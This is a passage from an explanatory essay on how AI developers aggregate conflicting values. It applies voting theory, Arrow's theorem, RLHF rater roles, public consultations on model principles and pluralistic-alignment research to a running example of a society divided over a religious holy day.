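People who think of groups as having equal standing, as Rawls thought of peoples, may prefer to give each group one vote. This prevents a large community from outvoting all the others on its own. But it also gives each of the 10 members of the minority faith six times as much voting weight as each of the 60 devout members. A defender could say that the minority needs the extra weight because it will otherwise lose every time. That seems a better argument for protecting the minority's religious practice than for giving it more influence over taxes and roads.

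One vote per group also rewards groups for splitting up. If the 48 divide into four congregations of 12, and the 12 dissenters form their own group, there are seven groups and the general rule passes by 4 to 3. It also passes with square-root weights, by 13.86 to 12.10. If each representative's weight equals the size of his group, splitting gains nothing because the total stays the same, but a single large group can rule alone. Anyone who wants to give small groups extra weight therefore needs a way to decide what counts as a group.

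If everyone has the same amount at stake, a utilitarian wants each representative's vote to reflect how many more members gain than lose, and doesn't care about equal power for its own sake. For the general rule, those differences are 36 in favor and 30 and 10 against, so the rule fails by 36 to 40, as it does in a direct vote. If the weights have to be fixed in advance, a utilitarian should base them on the expected differences. The weights are then proportional to the square root of group size if people vote independently, and closer to group size itself if members of each group think alike.

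A random sample of people could also decide, without any group representatives. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) analyses such samples, which include juries and the people whose ratings developers use to train language models. He proves that, on yes-or-no issues, a majority vote in a large enough sample comes close to satisfying as many people in the whole population as possible. Small samples are unreliable when opinion is closely divided. A random panel of nine people from the society of 100 would pass the general rule about 45 per cent of the time, although most people oppose it. Halving the margin of error requires about four times as many people in the sample.

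Qiu's measure gives every satisfied person the same value, so it ignores how much people care. In the example with losses of 71 and 96, the rule's supporters are a minority but have more to lose in total, so the rule fails under majority voting but wins under a utilitarian sum. Leaving external preferences out of the sum gives the same result as the vote. So a utilitarian can't settle how much each group should count without first deciding which of its members' wishes matter.

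### Three proposals

All these counts involve a single proposal that people accept or reject. Another difficulty arises when there are three or more options. Suppose someone proposes a registry in which each citizen records his religion and must then rest on its holy day, or on a day of his choice if he has no religion. The 48 like this less than the general rule but more than having no law. The individualists would rather obey the general rule than have the state record everyone's religion. The dissenters and the minority faith prefer the registry because it lets them keep a day of their own.

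| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 supporters | General rule | Registry | No law |
| 30 individualists | No law | General rule | Registry |
| 12 dissenters and 10 members of the minority faith | Registry | No law | General rule |

The general rule beats the registry by 78 to 22, the registry beats having no law by 70 to 30, and having no law beats the general rule by 52 to 48. The majority's preferences form a cycle, as they do with Sen's two readers, although here nobody has claimed a private right. If the assembly votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

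The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of turning people's rankings into a ranking for society can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a ranking whatever preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
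- No single person's preferences always prevail.

A points system, for example, avoids the circle. If each person gives two points to his first choice and one to his second, the general rule gets 126 points, the registry 92 and no law 82. But the system breaks the third condition. If the ballot offers only the general rule or no law, no law wins by 52 to 48. Adding the registry makes the general rule win, even though nobody has changed his mind about whether the general rule is better than no law.

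Qiu proves similar impossibility results for decisions based on a random sample, so choosing representatives by lot doesn't avoid the problem. Arrow's result applies to methods that use only rankings. A utilitarian avoids it by also comparing how strongly people feel, but then needs a common scale for the shopkeeper's lost takings and the believer's fear for his neighbours' souls. A society that can't agree on such a scale must accept at least one of the defects on Arrow's list. If it uses points, the devout community has a reason to get the registry onto the ballot even if none of its members wants one.

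## How do AI developers decide whose values count?

A company that builds an AI system faces choices much like those of someone who designs a ballot. The same system may answer questions from the devout community, its dissenters and everyone else, so the company has to choose whose judgments will shape the answers, how to combine those judgments and when to overrule them.

### How ratings and principles shape a language model

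A language model is a program that produces text. It first learns to predict which words come next in a very large collection of human writing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains that a model with only this training tends to reproduce whatever the writing contains, including abuse and prejudice. Developers therefore train it further, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its simplest form, this has four steps:

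1. People known as annotators or raters compare possible answers and say which is better, for example which is less harmful.
2. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their ratings.
3. The developer uses the ratings to train a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

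Written principles can replace many of the ratings. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a language model picks the answers that follow them better. This costs less than paying raters, but somebody still has to choose the principles. The model also learned how words like "harmful" are used from its training text, so its choices may reflect the views of the people who wrote that text.

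### Three routes to shared principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, argues that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if someone found it, evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who disagreed. Having a system learn from people's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because developers would still have to decide whose behaviour to include. Gabriel asks whether the data should leave out "unreasonable" people, and gives fundamentalists as an example. That could exclude the 48 people who want everyone to keep their holy day, and they might question who gets to decide what is unreasonable.

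He proposes looking for principles that people with different values could regard as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

One approach is to look for principles that people in different traditions already accept, each for their own reasons. Human rights are his main candidate, though he expects a trade-off. People widely accept rights against violence and interference, but these give an AI system little guidance about what to prioritise. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance but have less support.

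Published codes of AI ethics also seem to agree with one another. Gabriel cites a survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But interpretations of these principles differed between documents. Both sides of the dispute over the holy day could likewise sign a code that calls for fairness and still disagree about what is fair. Companies had also written the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented.

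Another way is to ask what principles people would choose for AI behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and he is less sure that they would want it open to human control. They might also want it to do the most for the worst off. He expects their choices to depend on the kind of AI, since a personal assistant and a system that runs a health service raise different issues.

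The remaining approach is social choice, which combines people's actual views. An AI system could continually add up people's preferences, or people could discuss and vote on its most important rules. Gabriel acknowledges that Arrow's theorem and related results rule out a perfect method, but thinks a democratic process could still give principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone cannot.

The three approaches treat the 48's wish for compulsory observance differently. Developers who look only for principles that everyone already shares will leave it out. Behind the veil, nobody knows whether they have that wish. In a vote, it counts but may lose. Gabriel thinks developers could combine the three approaches. He also says it may be necessary to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even where most people support those practices.

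### Claims instead of wishes

Suppose a devout father asks an AI assistant to help him write to his daughter, who is thinking of leaving their religious community. He wants the letter to warn her that she will lose her home if she leaves. If the assistant's only goal is to do what its user intends, it should make the threat as effective as it can.

Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that neither matching human intentions nor the popular formula of being helpful, honest and harmless is an adequate goal for AI, because neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved. In the father's case, being helpful favours him and being harmless favours his daughter, and the formula provides no way to weigh the two. They also think the usual justifications for both goals are of the wrong kind.

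Their alternative is to understand alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Presenting the argument in a talk at Oxford, Gabriel (2025) held that developers should align AI with principles that fair processes produce. He thought such principles would meet a standard of public justification and could vary with context.

Under this approach, the daughter's claims count, which they would not if only the user's wishes mattered. A developer might decide that the assistant should help her father say he is heartbroken, but not help him threaten to evict her. However, the father could reply that the community has a claim on his daughter too, and that God has a greater one. Someone has to decide whether these count as claims before they can be treated fairly. A process that recognises only the claims of individuals would rule out much of the father's case from the start.

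### Choosing principles for an AI behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested whether people choose different principles for an AI when they don't know how it will affect them. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies.

Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees, and expected a larger cash bonus for a larger harvest. The other three members were computer-controlled bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Chance placed each member in a field with many trees or few. An AI assistant was going to help the group, and the participant had to choose one of two principles for it:

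- Collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping members who already had the richest fields.
- Collect trees for the members who were most disadvantaged at the start.

Some participants chose before they knew which field they would have. A control group chose afterwards.

| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
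| 1 | Basic task, without real-time play | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Same task, larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Charts, with the principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helps the worst-off. A ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing that principle to about 72 per cent. The two large studies' estimates are more reliable and much smaller than the first study's 9.3.

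Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices. After the harvest, they assigned participants new fields and asked them which principle they would choose for another round. Some people had benefited from choosing to help the worst-off, but now had a rich field and would gain from the other principle. In the second study, 66 per cent of these people repeated their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen the largest total harvest and then moved to a poor field. Of these, 29 per cent repeated their choice, compared with 33 per cent in the control group.

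Fairness seemed to matter more than caution. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5 per cent for political orientation. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for other reasons.

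The results fit Rawls's prediction better than Harsanyi's, but participants had only two principles to choose from, so they couldn't choose a compromise. Earlier experiments had found support for principles that guarantee everyone a minimum and then increase the total.

A harder problem in applying these results to moral conflicts is that everyone in the game wanted the same thing. Trees worked like one of Rawls's primary goods, and participants disagreed only about who should get more of them. Behind the veil, participants didn't know which field they would have, but they still knew their own convictions. Suppose one member of the group had believed that harvesting on a holy day was a sin and that the whole group would share the guilt. The AI could not have used either principle to decide whether to harvest that day. It could have helped the worst-off member by collecting trees for him or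 by leaving all the trees alone, depending on whose beliefs were true.

For the same reason, the small effect of political orientation doesn't show that a veil can bring people of opposing faiths to agree. Left-wing and right-wing participants may agree about trees and still disagree about blasphemy. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that future studies offer more principles and compare cultures. Interviewed for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel described their work as a proof of concept with a relatively small number of participants in the United Kingdom. They said choosing principles for AI also required democratically legitimate methods.

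### What is a rater supposed to represent?

Participants in those studies chose a principle, but most people who rate a language model's answers judge one case at a time. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters might have. In the first, which he calls extension, they apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the second, they provide evidence, for example about whether an answer is accurate or whether a community finds it offensive. In the third, they have authority, as representatives of the population, to help decide how the system should behave.

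Suppose a user asks whether the law should make everybody keep the holy day. A rater who belongs to the 48 compares two answers and prefers the one that says yes. The developer's response should depend on the rater's role.

If the rater's job is to extend the developer's judgment, and the developer is a liberal, an illiberal rating is a mistake. The developer can overrule it, and can drop a rater who makes too many. Coyne puts InstructGPT, an OpenAI project from 2022, in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one of their tests for choosing raters was at least 75 per cent agreement with the researchers. A rater in this position is a delegate of the developers, not of the public. A theocratic company could use the same method to remove liberal raters.

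If the rater provides evidence about a fact, the developer has to judge how likely the rater is to know it. A member of the minority faith may know better than anyone else what a compulsory day of rest would do to him. Whether God commands the observance is also a question of fact if God exists, but the developer has no neutral way to decide which raters are experts on it.

Evidence about a community's opinions is easier to collect. When the developer is collecting that evidence, the illiberal rating is accurate data, and dropping it would falsify the survey. Coyne recommends keeping the proportions instead of recording only the majority's view, so the developer would record that 48 per cent preferred the first answer. But the developer can't work out whether the assistant should recommend a law just from knowing that 48 per cent of people favour it.

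If raters have authority, the developer has a reason to act on their decision even if he thinks it is wrong. Coyne thinks raters could have this authority only as a random or representative group from the population, and only if the developer agreed to let them decide. They would then resemble a small legislature, and the developer could not dismiss the supporter for giving an illiberal rating. A random group would also probably include some of the 12 dissenters, whom a developer might never hear from if he asked only the community's leaders.

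Coyne adds that the raters' discretion can be limited. If they are judging harm, for instance, their verdict must still count as a reasonable view of what harm is. A developer could use this condition to exclude the supporter's rating, much as Rawls and Scanlon use "reasonable" to limit which objections count.

The wording of the question put to raters matters too. Coyne thinks that asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all invites raters to use authority. It also invites external preferences, because raters have to judge what other people should be able to read. If they are asked only which answer they would like to receive, they can leave other users to their own choices.

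Coyne thinks the role of raters should depend on the task. He recommends that developers use their own judgment on style, treat raters' answers as evidence on accuracy and offensiveness, and give raters authority over political controversies. He also warns developers against claiming that raters represent the public while still overruling them, because the company would seem to have passed some of its responsibility to the public while keeping control.

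### Combining conflicting ratings

Even if raters have authority, the developer must turn their disagreement into scores. Developers commonly fit a reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. This method has some of the faults of a points system.

Suppose the society of 100 rates three answers. One recommends the general rule, one recommends the registry of everyone's religion, and one recommends no law. Each person compares every pair of answers once and picks the one whose recommendation he ranks higher. The fitted scores then put the answers in the same order as the earlier points system, with the general rule first and no law last.

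The scores also predict that a rater will prefer the general rule to having no law about 65 per cent of the time, although only 48 per cent of the raters did. If the raters had not seen the registry answer, having no law would have scored higher than the general rule. A developer can therefore affect the result by choosing which answers to show the raters, without changing anyone's opinion.

A developer could train a separate reward function on each group's ratings, instead of pooling the ratings, and treat these functions as a committee. The next table uses invented scores from 0 to 10 for three answers about the general rule.

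| Reward function for | Answer supports the rule | Answer takes no side | Answer opposes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 supporters | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 dissenters | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 individualists | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 members of the minority faith | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| *Average across all 100 people* | *6.06* | *3.94* | *3.52* |
| *Lowest score from any group* | *0* | *3* | *0* |

The answer that supports the rule has the highest average score. If each person votes for the answer their group scores highest, the answer that opposes the rule wins by 52 to 48. If the committee chooses the answer whose lowest score is highest, it picks the one that takes no side.

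An average makes sense only if the groups' scores are on the same scale. If the supporters' scores ran from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 10, the average would favour the answer that opposes the rule. Pairwise ratings don't provide a common scale, because they record only which answer a rater preferred, not how strongly. A reward function fitted to them gives two answers widely different scores when nearly all of a group's members prefer the same one, even if only mildly.

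Judging each answer by its lowest score protects small groups, but it also rewards stubbornness. A group can force the committee to choose its favourite answer by giving every other answer a zero, unless another group gives that favourite a zero too. Dissenters are protected only if the developer gives them their own reward function. If the developer combines all 60 members of the devout community into one group, their average score for the answer that supports the rule is 8.6, which hides the dissenters' score of 3.

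Coyne describes two research projects that take a similar approach. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues developed "jury learning", which models each rater separately and lets the developer decide which groups determine the result, and in what proportions. They said that since no system could satisfy every user, "we have to make a choice". In 2024, Shyam Ramesh and colleagues proposed a method that gives priority to the groups a model serves worst. The developer still has to choose the groups under both methods, but the choice is explicit.

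### What companies do

Developers have also asked the public to help write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the best-known early attempt, a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers and their partners used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to collect principles from the public. They combined these into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it. In Coyne's account, this method gives the public some authority over the principles, while the model supplies the judgment about how to apply them. The organisers also had influence, because they turned many contributions into one document.

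Anthropic itself wrote the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In its remarks on pluralism, the company asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, to help people on their own terms, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them. It suggests the golden rule and the veil of ignorance as aids to judgment.

Coyne discusses a similar case, in which a developer's own preference is to respect the judgments of a wider community. The company has thought about what other people could accept, but those people have no power to correct it if it is wrong. The word "reasonably" would also pose a familiar problem for the 48. They might welcome an assistant that explains their faith accurately, but still object that it won't treat the faith's claims on other people as binding.

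OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a consultation on it with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and gave reasons. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

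An average of 80 per cent could conceal a lot of exclusion. The average would be the same whether everybody agreed with the Model Spec four times out of five, or 80 people in every 100 always agreed and the other 20 never did. Those 20 might well share a faith or a culture. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreements among participants were important and that it had not yet explored them. It also noted that its staff had selected the prompts, that the sample was small for a global population, and that the model that applied the Model Spec had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings.

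Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a commercial vendor's summary, one of the changes clarified that the models may write political content on any subject for a broad audience, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them.

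OwnYourAI also lists two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the models to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI thought the risk of individual targeting on a large scale was too great. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI had already favoured in principle but postponed because it wanted more research and better safeguards.

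OpenAI had a fair reason not to treat the results as binding. Participants judged each response in isolation, and someone who likes one tailored political message may not have considered what would happen if a campaign sent out millions of them. But the public could only give its views, and OpenAI decided what to adopt. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Model Spec's highest-priority rules, which are the ones a divided public might most want to influence.

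Both proposals that OwnYourAI lists would have made the models more permissive, so they give little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a large majority demanded something illiberal, such as a ban on criticising a religion. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in public feedback of this kind.

### Should the public decide?

Gabriel gives several reasons for letting people vote on principles for AI. Groups may make better decisions than individuals, a majority vote lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, and giving everyone one vote treats them as equals. Voting can also make principles binding on people, which a company's good intentions cannot do. Coyne adds that if developers rely only on their own judgment, a few people with no special claim to decide will decide for everyone else.

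The main objection is that a majority can impose its values on a minority through an AI system as easily as through a law. Coyne notes that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win on other issues. But they may not win on other issues if the same faiths oppose each other every time. For example, the same 52 people could outvote the same 48 on each of ten questions about how an assistant should discuss religion.

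The result also depends on who can vote. The supporters of the general rule would win a vote within the devout community but lose one across the whole society. In a worldwide vote, the community's language and customs might hardly matter to anyone. A company that serves many countries has no obvious electorate, and if it lets its customers vote, it excludes people who don't use its product but are affected by it.

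Limits on what a majority may decide would protect minorities. Gabriel suggests human rights, which could rule out an assistant that helps people persecute one another, even if a majority voted for it. But someone would have to choose and interpret those rights, and people with illiberal views could object to them just as they object to Rawls's basic liberties. If a company sets the limits, it decides how much authority the public has. This may still be better than having no limits, and people would know whom to blame. Coyne points out that when developers hand decisions to raters or the public, it can become unclear who is responsible for the harm a system does.

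A vote is also less necessary for an assistant than for a law. The society of 100 can have only one general rule, but an assistant can discuss the holy day differently with a devout shopkeeper and with an individualist. But when the father asks for help with his threatening letter, the developer can't please both him and his daughter. The assistant will either write the threat or refuse, and the result affects the daughter even if she never uses the assistant.

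## Can an AI system speak for each community in its own terms?

An assistant that can answer different people differently may not need a single set of values. Its developer could try to make it speak for each community as the members would. Researchers call the general aim of designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ "pluralistic alignment".

### Three designs for pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralistic language model. The table shows how each might answer someone in the society of 100 who asks whether the law should make everyone keep the holy day.

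| Design | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Sets out the case for the rule and the case against it |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | Argues for the rule, if someone specifies a faith that requires it |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Says yes 48 per cent of the time and no 52 per cent of the time |

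The steerable model comes closest to a spokesperson, because its arguments start from convictions that someone else supplies. The distributional model represents people in Pitkin's descriptive sense, by resembling them. That is useful to a researcher who wants to test a survey before paying real respondents, but not to a believer who wants advice, because the answer she received would depend on chance. The Overton model, named after a term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, is more like a chairman, because it summarizes every side without representing anyone in particular.

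Whichever design a developer picks, he still has to decide whose values count. For an Overton model, he has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and answers that a significant part of the population would accept. Suppose only the 12 dissenters believe that their faith itself lets members leave freely, and the developer includes any view that at least 15 per cent of people hold. The dissenters' view would qualify in a poll of the devout community but not in a poll of the whole society. If the threshold is very low, the model may present a fringe claim as the equal of a well-supported one.

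The developer of a steerable model must decide which perspectives people may choose. Sorensen and colleagues would allow the developer to exclude some, such as hate speech, and they warn that a broad label can hide differences among the people it is supposed to describe. A distributional model needs a target population, and it will repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity unless the developer filters them out.

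### A spokesperson made from smaller models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that gives each community something like its own spokesperson. The developer takes several copies of a small language model and trains each one further on texts from a different community. When a user asks a question, every small model writes a comment on it, and a larger general model uses the comments to produce the answer. It can do this in three ways:

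- For an Overton answer, the main model summarises all the comments.
- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the perspective the user asked for, and bases its response on that.
- For a distributional answer, it estimates the probability of each possible answer separately for each comment. The system then averages these probabilities, giving each community a weight such as its share of the population.

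Because the predictions are averaged, an error about one community can distort the picture of a whole society. Suppose the devout community, the individualists and the minority faith have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the comments from the last two lead the main model to predict no support for the general rule. If the devout comment leads it to predict 80 per cent support among the devout, the total is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, which is correct. If the comment reads like a sermon and the main model predicts 95 per cent, the total is 57 per cent. The rule then appears to have a majority, much as it did when a delegate cast the dissenters' votes for it.

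The default version of the system has six small models, trained on mostly American left-wing, centrist and right-wing material from news outlets and social media. When the researchers compared its answers with international opinion surveys, the match with real opinion improved most for the United States, by 25.8 per cent, and least for Nigeria, by 9.3 per cent. They then added a model trained on descriptions of African culture, which reduced the remaining error for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7 per cent. Developers can add a missing community in this way without retraining the main model, which is a real advantage, but a single model for all of Africa represents its communities very coarsely.

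The main model also leaves out much of what the community models contribute and adds material of its own. On average, its summaries reflected only about 51 per cent of the community models' comments, and about 34 per cent of the sentences in those summaries had no basis in any comment.

Training on a community's own texts does have one advantage over collecting ratings, because the texts contain the reasons a spokesperson has to give. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that a ranking of preferences records what people chose but not why. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings make a disagreement about reasons look like a difference in taste. But Edelman and colleagues also doubt that unstructured text is a reliable record of values, partly because slogans can dominate it. They want more structured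 models of values and norms, though they admit that this work is still mostly theoretical.

Somebody also has to choose the training texts. A model trained on the devout community's sermons and rulings would produce arguments based on the community's official teaching. One trained on members' private letters might reveal much more doubt, but few members would agree to share them. The 12 dissenters have probably written the least in public, because they have the most to lose by doing so.

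### Do models portray groups accurately?

Much of what people write about a group comes from outsiders. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) examined whether this affects how a model portrays the group. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as a person with a particular identity, then compared its answers with what people of that identity wrote about themselves and what other people wrote when imitating them. For many identities, GPT-4's answers were more like the imitations, especially for white men, women, non-binary people, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. As possible explanations, the researchers suggest that outsiders often write about blind people and that white people seldom mention their own race.

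Devout communities may be in a similar position, since journalists and former members often write about them for a general audience. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and a model that sounds like an outsider may still get a group's opinions right. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) and *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026), both from September 2026, test this directly by comparing a real survey respondent's answer with the answer a model gives when it has a description of that person.

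| | Ziaei | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | World Values Survey, 12 countries on six continents | European Social Survey, 30 European and neighbouring countries |
| Answers used | 10,000, to six questions | Up to 42 from each of 685 people per country |
| Models | 11 existing models, and five versions trained further on survey answers | Two small open models |
| Description of the respondent | About 60 words on age, sex, country, religion and general values | Up to 20 facts, such as age, education, income and political leaning |
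| Test of disagreement within a country | Whether the simulated answers are as spread out as the real ones | Whether the model can tell one resident's views from another's |

Ziaei found that the models' answers showed less disagreement than people's. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on survey answers, predicted 57.9 per cent of responses exactly, but the standard deviation of its answers was only half that of people's. It reproduced 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, but only 11 per cent for Nigeria.

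If the devout community split 48 to 12 on a yes-or-no question, a simulation that kept half the spread would contain two or three dissenters out of 60 instead of 12. One that kept 11 per cent would contain about one dissenter in every 500 people. These figures are only an illustration, because the survey questions have longer scales. But a developer who relied on such a simulation might conclude that the community was practically unanimous.

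Some loss of spread is expected, because a model that has to guess each person's answer from 60 words will often choose the most common one. Ziaei checked this by letting two of the models choose more randomly among the likely answers, and the spread hardly changed. Training seems to cause much of the loss. Ziaei tested one family of models at successive stages of training. Before it had learned to follow instructions, its answers were 1.22 times as spread out as people's. After the first stage of that training, they were 0.59 times as spread out, while accuracy rose only from 50.3 to 51.2 per cent.

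However, the untrained model's wide spread doesn't show that its answers matched who disagreed with whom. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6 per cent of the time, more often than that model and about as often as GPT-4o. The test also covered only six questions, and the existing models in it were weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which might do better.

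Wang's results suggest that models rely heavily on country labels. When the description contained only a person's sex, age and year of birth, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding further facts about the person brought no consistent improvement. Within a country, the simulations hardly distinguished one person's views from another's. Wang also estimated each country's averages from its neighbours' survey results, without a language model, and these estimates were more accurate than any of the simulations. The two models Wang used were small enough to run on a single powerful graphics processor, and larger ones may do better.

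A model given only the information that a user belongs to the devout community may therefore describe a typical member fairly well but be unable to determine whether this user is one of the 12. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) proposes a statistical correction that widens the spread of a model's answers without changing their average. This could restore the right number of dissenters, but it wouldn't reveal which members dissent or why.

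Learning about the individual helps much more. Ziaei cites a 2024 project in which Park and colleagues gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with participants. The models matched participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that grouping people by the values evident in their judgments predicted their other judgments far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. Both results support something like Salkin's duty to consult, because they suggest that a model can speak for a person much better if she has told it what she thinks.

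### A view from everywhere

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes that a model trained on the writings of many communities might serve as an impartial judge between them rather than speak for each in turn. Rawls's veil is meant to produce impartiality by removing information about identity, and Neuman suggests that a language model might achieve it by accumulating that information. Its training data describes rich and poor, believers and atheists, but the model has no childhood, property or social class of its own. He calls this a "view from everywhere".

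A chooser with information about everyone's convictions is closer to Harsanyi's chooser than to Rawls's. But Harsanyi's chooser counts everyone equally, whereas people's influence on a language model depends on how much they wrote, whether their writing survived and which texts the developer selected. Neuman acknowledges that the training text is not a democratic sample of human experience, that wealthy and well-connected people produce more of it, and that marginalised groups may appear mainly through outsiders' descriptions.

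He also lists four reasons why a model might sound impartial:

- It may actually reason as Rawls recommends, by protecting basic liberties and the worst-off, whatever people's identities.
- It may produce a statistical compromise between the opinions in its training text.
- It may repeat the views of educated, English-speaking professionals.
- It may have learned in later training that people reward talk of fairness and inclusion.

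Since all four could lead to the same polite answer, Neuman proposes experiments to tell them apart. A researcher could give a model an identity, or tell it that it might turn out to be anyone, and see whether its decisions change. Using invented groups such as "Orins" and "Belans" would show whether the model responds to people's circumstances or to familiar labels. Another test would make a historically dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model still favors the group that usually gets sympathy. Comparing a model before and after its later training would help show where any impartiality came from.

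The abstract of Neuman's draft refers to data comparing people with models at both stages of training, but the draft only explains how to make such comparisons and reports no results. The view from everywhere is therefore still a hypothesis. Ziaei's findings are some reason to doubt it, because a model whose simulated Nigerians disagree only 11 per cent as much as real Nigerians has lost much of what it was supposed to take into account.

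Even if a model passed Neuman's tests, it would be reasoning like a Rawlsian, and the 48 would not regard that as representing every point of view. They might say that a model that gave theocratic traditions fair weight would fail the tests. Neuman recognizes this difficulty. He asks whether authoritarian positions should have equal influence and concludes that there is "no neutral answer".

He would let people use models for advice but not to make decisions for them. A committee might use a model to find an argument it has overlooked, but the people affected must be able to correct the model's description of them and take part in the decision. He uses the term "technocratic ventriloquism" for letting a simulated community stand in for a real one whose members have no voice. Even if a model correctly predicted all 100 votes, the society would still have a reason to hold the vote, because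 people want to be able to change their minds and hold somebody responsible for the result.

### Common principles or local norms

If no model can judge impartially between communities, each community could set its own rules for the assistants its members use. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare a diverse society to a patchwork quilt. They reject the assumption that rational people would agree on a single morality given enough time and information. Some disagreements persist even among educated people who have thought hard about them, so Leibo and colleagues think AI developers should focus on helping people live together.

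They recommend four design principles. AI systems should have information about the setting people use them in. Communities should be able to adapt those systems to their own norms, within wider limits that society sets. The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Authority over them should be divided among users, developers, platforms and regulators. In practice, one company could supply a general model and keep its basic safety rules, while others adapted it for particular communities.

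One of their arguments is that making an assistant behave the same way everywhere lowers its quality. A company that doesn't know whether its assistant will be used in a library or a casino has to make it acceptable in the strictest setting, which makes it bland in all of them. A comedy writer and a technical support desk need the same underlying model to behave differently. A devout user may want an assistant that knows the fasts and prayers and doesn't introduce every point of doctrine as something that "some people believe".

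Common principles let users know what to expect and give a dissenter the same protection whoever set up the assistant. Leibo and colleagues would reply that supposedly universal principles always import assumptions from some particular morality. That seems right, and it's one of the 48's objections to Rawls. But the patchwork that Leibo and colleagues propose also needs common principles, because it keeps society's wider limits and the supplier's safety rules. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much should be common.

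Local norms work best when they affect only people who want them. Suppose all the shops in the society of 100 sell through one online market, and the devout community sets the market's assistant to refuse orders on its holy day. This would impose the general rule on everybody without a vote. Leibo and colleagues recognise that communities' norms often affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and would leave such conflicts to courts, legislatures and negotiation.

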